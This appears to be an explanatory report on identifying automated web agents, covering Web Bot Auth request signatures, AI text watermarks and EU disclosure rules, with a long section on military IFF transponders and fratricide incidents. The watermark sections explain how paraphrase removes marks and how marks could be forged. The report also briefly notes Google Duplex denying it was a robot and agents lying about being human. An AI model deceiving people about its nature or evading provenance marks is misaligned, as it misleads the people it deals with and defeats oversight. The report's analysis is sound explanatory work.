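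Under the draft's rules, a verifier must not discard a stored key just because a fetch failed, or every outage would cancel an operator's keys across the web. But if the directory loads and the key is missing, the verifier must stop accepting the key, since the operator has probably withdrawn it. A verifier may cache a failed fetch for up to five minutes before trying again. Meunier and Major do not count a failed fetch as evidence about the signer, and they take the same view of unsigned requests.

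Careless key storage creates another weakness. Jonathan Hoyland warned at an IETF meeting in Montréal that anyone can host anyone's public key at their own address, according to the minutes (IETF, 2025). An impostor who copies a key this way still can't sign with it, because signing requires the private key. But if the shop files keys by fingerprint alone, an attacker can use its own key to impersonate another operator. The attacker publishes the key at attacker.example and sends a properly signed request, so the shop stores the key. The attacker then signs another request with the same key but gives assistant.example as the Signature-Agent. The shop finds the fingerprint in its files, verifies the signature, and credits the request to assistant.example. The real operator can't notice or stop this, because the shop never consults the operator's directory. The draft therefore requires verifiers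 to look up the address and the key together, so that a key counts only for the address that published it.

The lookup also carries a risk, since a stranger chooses the address that the shop's server contacts. An attacker could name a machine inside the shop's network, or a file so large that it ties up the server. Meunier and Major advise verifiers to refuse internal addresses and to limit the size and duration of each fetch.

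### From proposal to working-group draft

Thibault Meunier of Cloudflare wrote the first versions of *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic Architecture* alone. The second version was out by 7 May 2025 (Meunier, 2025). On 15 May, Cloudflare published the proposal, and Meunier presented two drafts to the IETF's HTTP group, one on signing requests and one on publishing keys (Meunier, 2025).

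Without waiting for the standard, Cloudflare began accepting these signatures in its Verified Bots programme on 1 July 2025, according to Rijo. On the same day it opened a private test of "pay per crawl", which charges crawlers for pages and so depends on knowing which crawler is making each request.

The IETF discussed the idea in Madrid that July and set up a working group on 23 October, according to IETF's *WG Action* (2025). At the next meeting, some participants wanted the group to define the problem before it took up any documents. The charter called for finished specifications by April 2026, but the group had not adopted any documents by then. Sandor Major of Google joined Meunier as co-author, and Meunier later merged the two drafts. The IETF (2026) agenda for July 2026 allotted 40 minutes each to their text and to a separate proposal, Anonymous Bot Authentication.

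The group adopted the merged draft on 1 September 2026, according to the document history in IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026). Adoption means the group now works from this text but can still change any part of it. The draft expires on 5 March 2027 unless a new version replaces it. The IETF met again in San Francisco from 14 to 20 November, according to NSRC's *Summary Workshop Information*, but as of early December public searches turn up neither minutes of a Web Bot Auth session there nor a later draft.

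Signature-Agent used to hold a plain address and now holds a labelled one, as in the example above, but some older clients still send the old form. The draft allows verifiers to accept both forms but doesn't require it, so a verifier that accepts only the new form may reject an honest agent whose software is only a year old.

### Who signs and who verifies

Several large operators now sign at least some of their agents' requests:

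| Operator | What it signs |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Requests from ChatGPT agent |
| Google | Some requests from Google-Agent |
| Meta | Some requests from its Muse agent and its Meta-WebIndexer crawler |
| Amazon | Browser traffic from Bedrock AgentCore, its service for running agents |
| Cloudflare | Requests from Browser Rendering, its cloud browser |
| Browserbase, Anchor Browser | Requests from the cloud browsers they run for customers |

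Amazon uses one key for the whole service but plans separate keys for its customers. Meta started signing requests around 12 October 2026 without announcing it. According to Rijo (2026), in *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test*, the bot-protection company DataDome noticed the change, and few of Meta's requests are signed so far.

Cloudflare checks signatures across its network and asks operators to register their key directories before it counts their traffic as verified. Google reports that the major bot-detection and traffic-filtering services support the protocol. Vercel, Shopify and Stytch also support it, according to Rijo. A small shop may therefore already be able to check signatures through a company it pays for hosting or protection.

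A valid signature does not lead Cloudflare to treat a visitor as human. Cloudflare always gives its own Browser Rendering a bot score of 1, which means the traffic is certainly automated. But it does distinguish between automated visitors by their keys. URL Scanner, a Cloudflare tool that runs on Browser Rendering, has its own signature and qualifies as a verified bot, while Browser Rendering as a whole does not, because many different customers direct it.

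Google has adopted signed requests cautiously. According to its *Changelog*, it introduced the Google-Agent name on 20 March 2026 and on 4 May published instructions for checking the agent's signatures. Google-Agent identifies itself as agent.bot.goog in signed requests. Google calls its use of the Web Bot Auth protocol experimental and tells site owners to keep checking network addresses as well. On 17 November it published separate advice on admitting Google-Agent, and the menu of that page still labels Web Bot Auth "experimental".

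While Google signs only some of its agent's requests, signatures help a shop recognise some genuine agents but hardly help it spot fakes. If, for example, Google signs 40 of every 100 genuine requests and impostors send another 20 unsigned requests under the same name, the shop can safely admit the 40 signed ones. Rejecting everything else that claims to be Google-Agent would stop the 20 fake requests but also turn away 60 genuine ones, so the shop has to sort those 80 by network address. If Google signed every request and announced that it did, an unsigned request under its name would be suspect.

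### Card payments

Card companies were among the early adopters. In October 2025, Cloudflare worked with Visa and Mastercard to build Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol and Mastercard's Agent Pay on the same foundation as Web Bot Auth, according to Rijo. Both protocols are meant to let a shop recognise a shopping agent. Mastercard and the Dutch bank Rabobank have since completed the first card payment by an agent in the Netherlands.

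Request signatures suit this purpose because RFC 9421 lets senders choose what to sign. The tag can mark a signature as meant for a payment, so that a shop doesn't mistake permission to browse for an order. An agent can also add its own headers to a request and sign them, for example to refer to a payment or a customer account.

The signature on a payment request needs to cover much more than the minimum in Web Bot Auth. A signature over only the shop's domain name doesn't protect the content of the order, which usually includes the price and quantity. Someone who captured such a signature could attach it to an order for ten items instead of one. The signature should therefore also cover a digest of the order and a nonce, and it should expire quickly.

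Even a valid signature does not show that the customer allowed the order. Before taking the money, the shop or the card company has to compare the order with separate evidence of the limits the customer set, such as a delegation token.

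## Watermarks and AI disclosure

A signed request matters only until the shop answers it, and the signature in the example above expires after a minute. Agents also produce longer-lasting content, such as product reviews, emails to customer service and pictures. A watermark is a statistical or embedded mark in such content that a detector can use to tell that an AI system produced it.

Suppose a customer asks ChatGPT to write a review of the running shoes and pastes it into the shop's website. If the wording has a watermark, the mark will still be there when another site copies the review or a researcher examines it five years later. Copying a signed request is an attack, but a watermark has to survive copying to be useful. The mark identifies the system that generated the words, not the person or agent who sent them. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains that Claude's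 mark contains nothing about the user, their organisation or the chat. A watermark also can't replace a request signature, because a request for a product page contains hardly any wording to mark.

### How a text watermark works

The marks in current use descend from several lines of research, and the easiest method to follow is the green list, which Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, proposed. A language model writes one token at a time. It gives each token in its vocabulary, typically 50,000 or more, a score, converts the scores into probabilities and draws the next token at random from them. The watermark changes this process as follows:

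1. The software computes a number from the previous token and uses it to start a random number generator.
2. The generator splits the vocabulary into a green list, which contains a fixed share γ (gamma) of all tokens, and a red list with the rest.
3. The software adds a fixed amount δ (delta) to the score of every green token.
4. The model draws the next token from the adjusted probabilities, and the process repeats with a new green list.

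Suppose the model is equally likely to call the soles "soft" or "springy", and only "soft" is green. With δ = 2, the chance of "soft" rises from 50% to 88%. But if the model is 99.9% sure of the next token and that token is red, its chance falls to 99.3% at worst. The watermark therefore builds up where the model has a real choice of words and hardly affects text that has to be exact, such as computer code. Kirchenbauer and colleagues also describe a stricter version that bans red tokens, but it could stop a model from writing "Obama" after "Barack".

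The detector doesn't need the model. It reconstructs the green list for each token from the token before it, counts the green tokens and computes a score:

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Here T is the number of tokens and g is the number of green ones. A writer who doesn't know the lists will pick about γT green tokens by chance, so the numerator is the surplus over that number. The denominator is the standard deviation, which measures how much the count usually varies by chance.

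For a review of T = 200 tokens with γ = 0.25, chance would give about 50 green tokens, with a standard deviation of about 6.1. If the detector counts 90, z = 40 / 6.1 ≈ 6.5. Chance would produce such a count less than once in a billion reviews. Kirchenbauer and colleagues report a watermark when z is above 4, which here means at least 75 green tokens. In theory, that threshold wrongly flags about 3 in 100,000 unmarked texts.

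In a test on about 500 news-like passages of 200 tokens from a small model, this time with half the vocabulary on the green list, the method detected 98.4% of them. In most of the missed passages, the model had little choice of words, typically because it was reciting memorised human text.

The theoretical rate of false alarms is too low because it treats tokens as independent coin flips, while real writing repeats itself. If "shoes" is green after "running", a person who writes "running shoes" twenty times collects twenty green tokens. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest counting each repeated pair only once. *Flip, Don't Shuffle* (2026) still found that the scores of 4,000 unmarked passages written by a model departed somewhat from the bell curve the theory assumes. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) also reports more false alarms from this test than the theory predicts. Anyone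 relying on a detector therefore needs to know its error rate on real text written by people.

### What a score near zero means

If the detector finds 52 green tokens in the 200-token review, z is about 0.3, so it has failed to find the mark. This doesn't show that a person wrote the review. The test only measures whether the review has more green tokens than chance would produce, and text from an AI model without a watermark wouldn't be expected to have more than a person's would. A model from another company has a different key or method, so its text would score near zero too.

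Even a marked text can score near zero after editing. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists heavy editing, paraphrase, translation and very short passages among the reasons Claude's text may have no detectable mark. To rule out AI authorship, the shop would need a reliable detector for every model in the world, including those that people run on their own computers without any mark.

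Anthropic's mark shows only that Claude was probably involved in producing a text, and people also use Claude to translate and summarise. If a customer writes a review in Portuguese and Claude translates it, Claude chooses every English word, so the translation carries the mark although the opinion is the customer's. If Claude only corrects the commas, there may be too few changes for the mark to be detectable.

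### Text marks in current use

Google DeepMind has marked text from the Gemini models with its SynthID watermark since 2024, according to Every's *How Claude’s Text Watermarks Work*. Claude uses a version of the same method. The method replaces the random number that settles each choice of word with one computed from a secret key and the preceding few words, rather than favouring a green list. The words still look random to a reader, but someone with the key can check whether they match the computed numbers.

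OpenAI announced its own watermarking method, textGrain, on 5 October 2026. Its lead author, Li Xiang, gave 樊 a simplified example (*AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*, 2026). Suppose a model is equally likely to call the weather "warm" or "cold". Half of the possible keys raise the chance of "warm" to 70%, and the other half lower it to 30%. Averaged over the keys, the two words stay equally likely, but a detector that has the key can check whether a text favors the words that key made more likely.

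Companies differ in which text they watermark. Anthropic marks text worldwide because it has no durable way to limit the mark to one region, and by early December 2026 it had extended marking to many older models. On six of those, the mark may be unreliable if a customer changes the settings that control how the model picks words. OpenAI marks eligible ChatGPT and Codex text by default only in the European Union, but business customers elsewhere can switch the mark on (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*). A review written with ChatGPT may therefore be marked for a customer in Lisbon but not for one in Chicago.

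With the threshold set to allow 1% false positives, OpenAI's detector found the mark in about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and 95% of 400-token ones. Detection rates for mathematics were substantially lower. *Keyrings and TextOrca*, published by the French company Mistral on 2 December, reports 91% to 95% detection at 0.1% false positives for its method. Each company ran its own tests, so the figures don't show which method is better. Anthropic had published no error rates as of August (The Next Web, 2026).

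The effect of a 1% false-positive rate depends on how common marked text is. Suppose the shop checks 1,000 reviews of 200 tokens each, and 100 of them have OpenAI's mark. The detector would find 80 of these and wrongly flag about 9 of the other 900, so about nine in ten flags would be right. If only 10 reviews had the mark, it would find 8 and wrongly flag about 10, so most flags would be wrong. Brookings, a research institute, considers even a 1% rate unlikely to be good enough for spam detection or education.

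The shop probably can't run this check. OpenAI gives detector access only to approved researchers and expert organisations, and Anthropic to groups such as regulators, fact-checkers and some business customers. The shop can see that a request is signed even if it can't fetch the key, but without a detector it can't tell a marked review from an unmarked one, so "unverifiable" and "absent" look the same. There is also no "failed" result, because a badly damaged watermark looks like no watermark. *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark* (Ball, 2026) calls this situation "Machine-Only Transparency", since the people who see the content learn nothing from the mark.

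### Signed labels on files

Pictures and other files can also carry a signed label. The common standard is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. Software that creates or edits a file attaches a note about the file's origin and signs the note, much as an operator signs a request. Anyone with suitable software can check the signature, and Anthropic and OpenAI offer free tools for this.

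The label is stored alongside the picture, so it is easy to lose. OpenAI notes that uploading an image, changing its format or taking a screenshot can remove the label. Since May 2026, the company has therefore also marked its images with SynthID, which is embedded in the picture itself.

| | What it identifies | What commonly destroys it | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed request | The domain that published the key | A relay that changes a signed part | Any site that can fetch the key |
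| Text watermark | The company whose model chose the words | Rewriting or translation | The company and those it admits |
| Signed file label | The company whose software signed the file | Screenshots and format changes | Anyone with suitable software |

### Why forgery does more damage than removal

Ordinary editing can badly weaken a text watermark. 樊 reports that in OpenAI's tests on 400-token texts, swapping 10% of the words for synonyms cut detection from 92% to 66%, and swapping 25% cut it to 17%. This happens partly because the pattern at each word usually depends on the words before it. If it depended on the previous four, replacing a quarter of the words at random would leave all five words unchanged at only about 24% of positions (0.75⁵ ≈ 0.237).

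Kirchenbauer and colleagues calculated that removing their mark from a long text would require changing roughly a quarter of it or more, even with full knowledge of the green lists. But this applies to the strict version, in which every token starts out green. A mark that only makes green tokens more likely has a weaker signal, so fewer changes would remove it. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations. The Next Web concludes that Anthropic's mark catches honest users and misses those who deliberately evade it, which is plausible for text marks in general, given the published numbers.

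Forgery, or putting a company's mark on text its model didn't write, has had less public attention than removal. A study for the European Commission (2026) includes how hard a mark is to learn and forge in its assessment of a method's reliability. Anthropic's two explanations of its watermark discuss removal but not forgery.

Removal makes a watermark less useful without making it misleading. Suppose a shop's detector would normally flag 80 watermarked reviews. If people strip the mark from 40 of them, the shop finds only the other 40, but it can trust those results as much as before. If forgers instead add the mark to 40 reviews by real customers, the detector flags 120 reviews, and a third of those results are false. The shop might then delete honest reviews, and anyone whose text really did come from the model could claim that a forger had added the mark. A forger could also make it look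 as if a company's model had written a threat or a libel.

Protecting a text watermark against forgery makes it harder for outsiders to check. Anyone with the public key can verify a digital signature but can't use that key to sign. In the green-list method, the detector uses the same lists as the model's software, so anyone who can check the watermark independently can also produce it. A company can keep the lists secret and run the checks itself, but then everyone else has to ask the company and trust its answer.

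### Laws that require AI systems to disclose themselves

Lawmakers and researchers have also proposed a simpler signal, in which an AI system tells people what it is. Stanford HAI's *The Shibboleth Rule for Artificial Agents* (2021) proposes that any autonomous AI should have to identify itself when a person or another agent asks. It would answer with a cryptographic token showing that it is artificial and which product it is. A system that learns and adapts would also have to include a fingerprint of its ownership and training history.

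The researchers were thinking of Google Duplex, a telephone assistant demonstrated in 2018 that said "um" and "uh" like a person. Duplex claimed Irish heritage and denied being a robot when The New York Times tested it in 2019. A token would give investigators a definite test, but the researchers left several problems open. People might pretend to be bots to escape blame, so the rule would need some protection against fake tokens. It's also unclear whether the rule should apply when a human clerk types short notes and a chatbot turns them into full replies.

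California already had a narrower law. Since July 2019, it has prohibited using a bot to intentionally mislead someone online in order to encourage a purchase or influence a vote. Because a violation requires intent to mislead, using a bot without disclosing it isn't enough to break the law.

The European Union's AI Act goes further. The transparency rules in its Article 50 took effect on 2 August 2026 and divide the duties between providers, which develop AI systems, and deployers, which use them:

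- Providers must make sure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious, as FEDIL's *AI Act update* explains.
- Providers must mark generated text, images, audio and video in a form that machines can detect. This is why several companies introduced text watermarks in 2026.
- Deployers must disclose deepfakes and some AI-generated text on matters of public interest, according to Kovalchuk (2026), in *Can the EU AI Act’s Transparency Rules Strengthen Democratic Resilience?*. AI-assisted text that a person reviews under editorial control is exempt, as the software vendor Usercentrics notes.

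Systems on the market before 2 August had until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that entered into force on 27 July, granted this extension. The law firm Ropes & Gray describes it as the only extension to Article 50, so the duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI was never postponed. Breaches can cost up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to FEDIL, Luxembourg's industry federation.

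The EU AI Act has no separate category for agents. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the European Commission's help desk for the Act considers the transparency rules in Article 50 to apply to agents meant to interact with people or generate content. So an agent that writes to a shop's customer service seems to be covered, at least if a person reads the message. An agent that only loads product pages interacts with a web server, and the duty to inform people doesn't obviously require it to sign those requests. A missing Web Bot Auth signature is therefore not in itself a breach of Article 50.

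### What silence means when disclosure is a legal duty

Suppose the shop's staff in Lisbon answer 1,000 chats: 900 from people, 90 from agents with honest operators and 10 from fraudsters' agents. Without a disclosure law, none of the agents identifies itself, and 1% of the silent customers are fraudsters' agents. If a law leads 72 of the 90 honest agents to disclose what they are, and the fraudsters ignore it, the fraudsters' share of the remaining 928 silent customers rises only to about 1.1%. Staff still learn little about any one customer from silence, because most silent customers are people, who have nothing to disclose.

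But the law makes a large difference once the staff learn in some other way that a silent customer is an agent, for example because it answers three long questions within a second. Fraudsters ran 10 of the 100 silent agents before the law, and 10 of the 28 (about 36%) after it. Most silent agents in this example still have honest operators, who may have misunderstood the law or thought it obvious that the customer was an AI.

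Staff can also ask whether a customer is human. The answer alone isn't proof, since a person and a lying agent will both say yes. A shibboleth token wouldn't resolve the uncertainty either, because it can prove that a customer is an AI, but people have no equivalent token to prove they are human. Still, a false answer is harder to excuse than silence, because the operator of an agent that lied can't claim the question never came up.

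## What a missing transponder reply has meant

Radar shows where an aircraft is, but friendly and enemy aircraft can look alike on the screen. Since the Second World War, air forces have therefore fitted their aircraft with transponders, radio devices that answer an interrogation signal with a coded reply. The correct reply identifies an aircraft as friendly. When an aircraft hasn't replied, military crews have had to decide what to do about it, often within minutes.

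### How an interrogation works

The interrogator's antenna points the same way as the radar's. When the radar picks up an aircraft, the interrogator sends a query in that direction, and the aircraft's transponder answers. The operator then sees the reply next to the radar echo.

The Office of Technology Assessment's *Avoiding Fratricide of Air and Sea Targets*, part of a 1993 study for the US Congress, describes the basic query as a pair of radio pulses. The gap between them shows what the operator is asking for: a military code if the gap is 3 or 5 microseconds (Modes 1 and 2), or the code that civil air traffic control also uses if it is 8 microseconds (Mode 3).

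The reply begins and ends with a pulse and has twelve time slots in between. Each slot either contains a pulse or is empty, which allows 2¹² = 4,096 codes. Operators write a code as four digits from 0 to 7, with three slots per digit. The emergency code, 7700, has pulses in the six slots for the first two digits and none in the other six.

None of this is secret, so a false civil code is about as easy to send as a false browser name. The main changes over the years concerned what makes a transponder answer:

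| System | What triggers a reply | How an enemy could exploit it |
|---|---|---|
| Mark I and II (around 1940) | A pulse from a radar on one of the frequencies the set scans | Send pulses on those frequencies |
| Mark III (1941) | A pulse in a band set aside for identification | Send pulses in that band |
| Mark X (after the war) | Two pulses with the agreed gap | Copy the gap, or copy a reply |
| Mark XII, Mode 4 (1960s) | An encrypted query | Record a genuine query and send it again |
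| Mark XIIA, Mode 5 (now standard in NATO) | An encrypted query with a code that soon expires | Resend a query within seconds, or steal the keys |

By 1953, governments had released the Mark X format for civil use, and airliners still use its descendants. Military crews also needed a mode that outsiders could neither trigger nor imitate, and Mode 4 met that need. A Mode 4 query has four timing pulses followed by up to 32 pulses of encrypted data, and the transponder ignores any query that fails verification. The reply is three pulses, sent after one of 16 possible delays. If the interrogator accepts only the correct delay, an impostor who guesses has a 1 in 16 chance of being right once and a 1 in 65,536 chance of being right four times in a row.

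Mode 4 is vulnerable to replay attacks, which also threaten signed web requests. An enemy who records a genuine query can rebroadcast it and make friendly aircraft reveal their positions. According to European Security & Defence, a trade magazine, Mode 4 codes changed once a day, whereas Mode 5 codes change every few seconds. Changing codes that often requires an accurate clock in every set, much as an expiry time on a web signature requires the signer and the verifier to agree on the time.

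Mode 5 also has a last safeguard, called "Lethal Interrogation" in *Mark XIIA Mode 5 IFF*, a report by DOT&E, the Pentagon's weapons-testing office. Just before firing, a crew sends a special query that the target's transponder should answer even if the pilot has put it on standby. In a 2013 joint exercise off the US East Coast, Patriot missile batteries and ships with the Aegis combat system had trouble fully using this feature.

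### Why silence does not identify an enemy

A correct encrypted reply is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly. The reverse doesn't hold, as the Office of Technology Assessment's *Who Goes There* (1993) explains, because a neutral aircraft or a friend with a broken transponder will also be silent. IFF therefore sorts aircraft into friends and unknowns, despite its name. There are many innocent reasons for a missing reply:

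- The aircraft has no suitable transponder. It may be a civil aircraft, or belong to an ally with older equipment. Mode 4 lost its NATO certification in June 2020, but India and South Africa kept using it, and Mode 5 equipment isn't compatible with it.
- The transponder has failed, perhaps because of battle damage.
- The crew has loaded the wrong code or an old key.
- The crew has switched the transponder off to avoid detection.
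- The transponder is overloaded. In busy airspace, an aircraft can receive hundreds of queries a second.
- Two replies overlap. A reply lasts 20.3 microseconds, in which radio waves travel about 6 kilometres. Since the query has to go out and the reply has to come back, replies can overlap if one aircraft is less than about 3 kilometres farther from the radar than the other.
- Somebody is jamming the signal.
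- The interrogator is at fault. In the 2013 exercise, the Aegis system couldn't join at first because the Navy's published instructions for starting its Mode 5 interrogator were wrong.

Encryption makes a missing reply harder to interpret. A transponder with yesterday's key rejects a genuine query as fake and doesn't reply, so the interrogating crew can't tell whether the aircraft has the wrong key or no transponder. A website, by contrast, can tell a request with a bad signature from one with no signature.

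A crew needs non-cooperative identification to find enemies among the unknowns. For example, a radar can pick up the characteristic flicker of an aircraft's engine blades, or a surveillance aircraft may have tracked the unknown from an enemy airfield. These methods can also be wrong, partly because opposing forces can own the same equipment. Iraq and France fought on opposite sides in the 1991 Gulf War, and both flew some of the same French-made aircraft.

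The two kinds of identification work better together. In an example from the Office of Technology Assessment, each method alone mistakes 10% of friends for enemies. If a crew fires only when both methods identify an aircraft as an enemy, it endangers only 1% of friends (10% of 10%). That figure assumes the two methods fail independently, but battle damage can both disable a transponder and change how an aircraft looks on radar.

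### Who has to prove what

Many crews have expected an unknown aircraft to prove itself friendly. A 1989 article in *Proceedings*, the magazine of the U.S. Naval Institute, said this had been the rule for many years, and that an aircraft that failed to do so would "almost certainly" be judged hostile and attacked. But four years later, the Office of Technology Assessment reported that most shooters would hesitate to fire if a missing reply were their only reason.

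These accounts differ partly because crews defend different things. An aircraft carrier has thousands of people aboard, and a single attacker that gets through can disable it. During hostilities, the US Navy therefore presumed that an approaching aircraft was hostile unless it could show that it was friendly or at least no threat. Fighters defending a large area held fire until they had positive evidence that an aircraft was hostile, because missile batteries or other fighters behind them could still stop an enemy they let past. A missing reply could therefore lead to an attack near a carrier and to further checks by these fighters, even if it was equally strong evidence in both cases.

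Fear also affects the decision. In training exercises, gunners who had just come under simulated air attack were much more likely to judge the next aircraft hostile. The *Proceedings* article describes an example from the Allied invasion of Sicily in July 1943, when 144 American transport planes flew in 2,000 paratroopers. The planes followed an agreed corridor and showed the agreed amber lights, but many gunners either didn't know about the signal or disregarded it. German bombers had been attacking the fleet and the beachhead, and not every unit had been warned that friendly planes were coming. American gunners destroyed 23 of the planes, and 229 paratroopers were killed, wounded or missing.

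During the 1991 Gulf War, commanders took the opposite approach and barred Patriot batteries from firing at aircraft. Friendly aircraft often strayed into the Army's air defence zones, and no ground unit shot one down. But the Patriots contributed almost nothing to the defence against enemy aircraft, according to the Office of Technology Assessment. The coalition could accept this because it controlled the air and had other ways to stop Iraqi planes.

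### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down the airliner Iran Air 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) found that the airliner's transponder sent a civil Mode 3 code, 6760, from take-off until the missiles hit. The ship's main system recorded that code correctly.

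An operator on the ship also picked up a brief Mode 2 reply with the code 1100, which the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The airliner couldn't have sent it, because its transponder had no Mode 2. The operator had set his equipment to listen for replies from around Bandar Abbas, an airport that both airliners and fighters used. The equipment kept listening to that area as the airliner flew away, and unusual weather was carrying radio signals farther than normal. According to *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), an account by the director of the US Navy's history office, the reply probably came from an F-14 on the ground. The operator attributed it to the airliner and announced an F-14.

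The airliner's silence on the radio made matters worse. The *Vincennes* and another American ship, the *Sides*, sent about ten warnings and got no answer. Most went out on a military distress frequency that airliners don't normally use, and none went out on air traffic control frequencies. The warnings also didn't make clear which aircraft the ships were calling. The pilot was busy talking to controllers during a short flight, and nobody knows whether he heard any of the warnings.

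The ship had first labelled the airliner "unidentified assumed hostile". Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reviewed the investigation and thought that the crew would probably still have fired if that label had stayed and nobody had falsely reported an F-14. He argued that the civil code alone could not have cleared the aircraft, because an attacker could send a civil code or none at all. Iranian F-4s that threatened American ships on 18 April had sent no code all day, and Iranian military aircraft sometimes sent civil codes and followed airline routes.

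Crowe was right that a civil code was weak evidence, but other evidence was available. The captain of the *Sides* also heard that the contact was an F-14. He had his ship's missile radar track it, which would probably have made a fighter react, but it didn't react. He saw it climb steadily and detected no fighter radar, so he concluded that it was an airliner. Unlike the captain of the *Vincennes*, he wasn't in a gun battle with Iranian speedboats, but his reasoning shows that a crew could have identified the airliner without a reply from it.

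The *Vincennes* had the same information about altitude. Its recordings show the airliner climbing to 13,500 feet, but one of its crew repeatedly reported that the plane was descending. The investigation attributed this to stress and a tendency to see what one expects. Cox attributes it to the computer, which had given the airliner a new track number and reassigned its old one to a US Navy jet that was descending. When the captain asked about the old number, he got accurate information about the jet instead of the airliner.

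### Black Hawks over Iraq

In April 1994, two American F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. The helicopters were carrying Kurdish representatives and officers from four countries through an area closed to Iraqi aircraft. The fighters were supposed to check that the area was clear before other friendly aircraft entered, and their pilots didn't know that the Black Hawks were already there.

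The helicopters' transponders were set to the wrong code for that area, and the F-15 pilots reported getting no positive reply they could rely on. The general who led the Air Force investigation blamed the code. But GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review by the auditors of the US Congress, rejected that explanation because, with the settings the pilots described, some of their queries should have produced a reply whatever code the helicopters were using. A later Air Force analysis couldn't establish why the pilots had received none. Nobody knows for certain whether the transponders failed to reply, the fighters failed to receive the reply, or the pilots missed it.

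The attack resulted from a mistaken visual identification as well as the missing reply. The rules required the pilots to identify the helicopters by sight. Each made one pass, probably too fast and too far away to see the markings. The lead pilot mistook the Black Hawks for Iraqi Hinds, a Soviet-built type. His wingman couldn't identify them but didn't tell him.

There were other chances to prevent the mistake. The crew of an airborne control plane had electronic information that friendly aircraft were nearby but didn't pass it on when the fighters twice reported unknown contacts. The fighter pilots were required to report an unidentified aircraft to a commander aboard the plane, who had the authority to stop them. Officials told GAO that this rule existed to slow such encounters, and that the helicopters had posed no threat. Within a day, commanders changed the rules of engagement and began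 adding helicopter flight times to the daily schedule.

### The Tornado and later losses

In a clearer case of a missing reply, a US Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado in March 2003 as it returned to Kuwait from a mission over Iraq, killing both crew members. European Security & Defence notes that the aircraft's faulty IFF system was partly to blame. The British board of inquiry found no evidence that the Tornado had answered any interrogation during the flight. It thought the most likely cause was a power failure in the IFF system that gave the crew no warning.

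Even here, the missing reply was only part of the reason for the attack. The Patriot's computer had classified the descending jet as a missile that homes in on radars. A missile wouldn't answer an interrogation, so the lack of a reply fitted the mistaken classification. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide and believed they were the target. The board also criticised the crew's training and the criteria the computer used to classify missiles, and found that the battery hadn't loaded the codes for Mode 1, the unencrypted military mode. A working transponder, a better classification rule or a longer wait might each have saved the Tornado.

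In December 2024, the crew of the US cruiser *Gettysburg* mistook an American F/A-18 for an anti-ship missile and shot it down over the Red Sea. The jet was operating from the carrier that the cruiser was protecting, and both of its crew members ejected and survived. The cruiser also fired at a second F/A-18 and missed. The Navy's investigation, released a year later, described problems with the cruiser's identification and data-sharing equipment, as well as poor coordination and training. When a ship's own equipment is unreliable, a missing reply is weak evidence of what an aircraft is.

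In March 2026, three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait. US Central Command said that Kuwaiti air defences had shot them down by mistake during Iranian attacks, and that all six crew members survived. Its initial statement did not describe the transponder signals, so it does not show whether a reply was missing, misread or never requested.

The Tornado is the only one of the four earlier cases in which a friendly transponder clearly didn't reply. Iran Air 655 sent its code properly, but the warship's crew attached another aircraft's code to it. A better transponder on the airliner wouldn't have prevented that error. The reason for the missing reply from the Black Hawks is unknown, and the known equipment problems in the F/A-18 case were on the ship that fired. In all four cases, the shooters also mistook the aircraft for something specific, such as a fighter or a missile.

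### Why friends switch off

A transponder's reply can also help an enemy. During the Vietnam War, American engineers built a device code-named Combat Tree, which let F-4 crews interrogate the Soviet-made transponders on North Vietnamese MiG fighters. These transponders protected the MiGs from their own side's missiles, but their replies also showed American crews where the MiGs were, and that they were enemies, before the crews could see them. The crews could then use that information to target the MiGs with missiles.

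American pilots also feared that a query, even a friendly one, would make the transponder reveal their position. Several told the Office of Technology Assessment that they had turned off their transponders as soon as they entered enemy airspace during the Vietnam War. Others had done so more recently on flights near potentially hostile forces around the Mediterranean. So friendly aircraft are more likely to be silent near the enemy, which is also where crews are most likely to treat silence as hostile.

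Encrypted queries reduce the danger because the transponder ignores queries from outsiders, but they don't hide the radio signal it sends when it replies to a friend. The last query in Mode 5 lets a pilot stay silent for most of a mission and still have the transponder answer a friendly crew that is about to fire. It can't help a pilot whose transponder is broken or has the wrong key.

### How civil aviation treats a silent aircraft

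Civil controllers presume the opposite. If an airliner's transponder stops replying, the likely explanations are an equipment fault or a crew mistake, and the immediate danger is a collision. Ordinary radar still shows roughly where the aircraft is, but many air traffic radars can't measure its altitude. The controller radios the crew, asks them to check or restart the transponder, and keeps other traffic well clear.

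A crew can also use the transponder to report what is wrong. Code 7700 signals an emergency, 7600 a failed radio and 7500 a hijacking. A pilot who can't talk to controllers can therefore still tell them why. Web Bot Auth has no equivalent codes, so an operator whose signing system has failed has no standard way to tell a shop.

If nobody can reach the aircraft, the country it is flying over may send fighters to look at it. Under the rules of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for air travel, states should intercept civil aircraft only as a last resort. The fighter pilot approaches carefully, tries the emergency radio frequency and rocks the fighter's wings. The airliner's crew rocks its wings in reply and follows. The wing signals work without a transponder or a shared language, as long as someone in the cockpit can respond.

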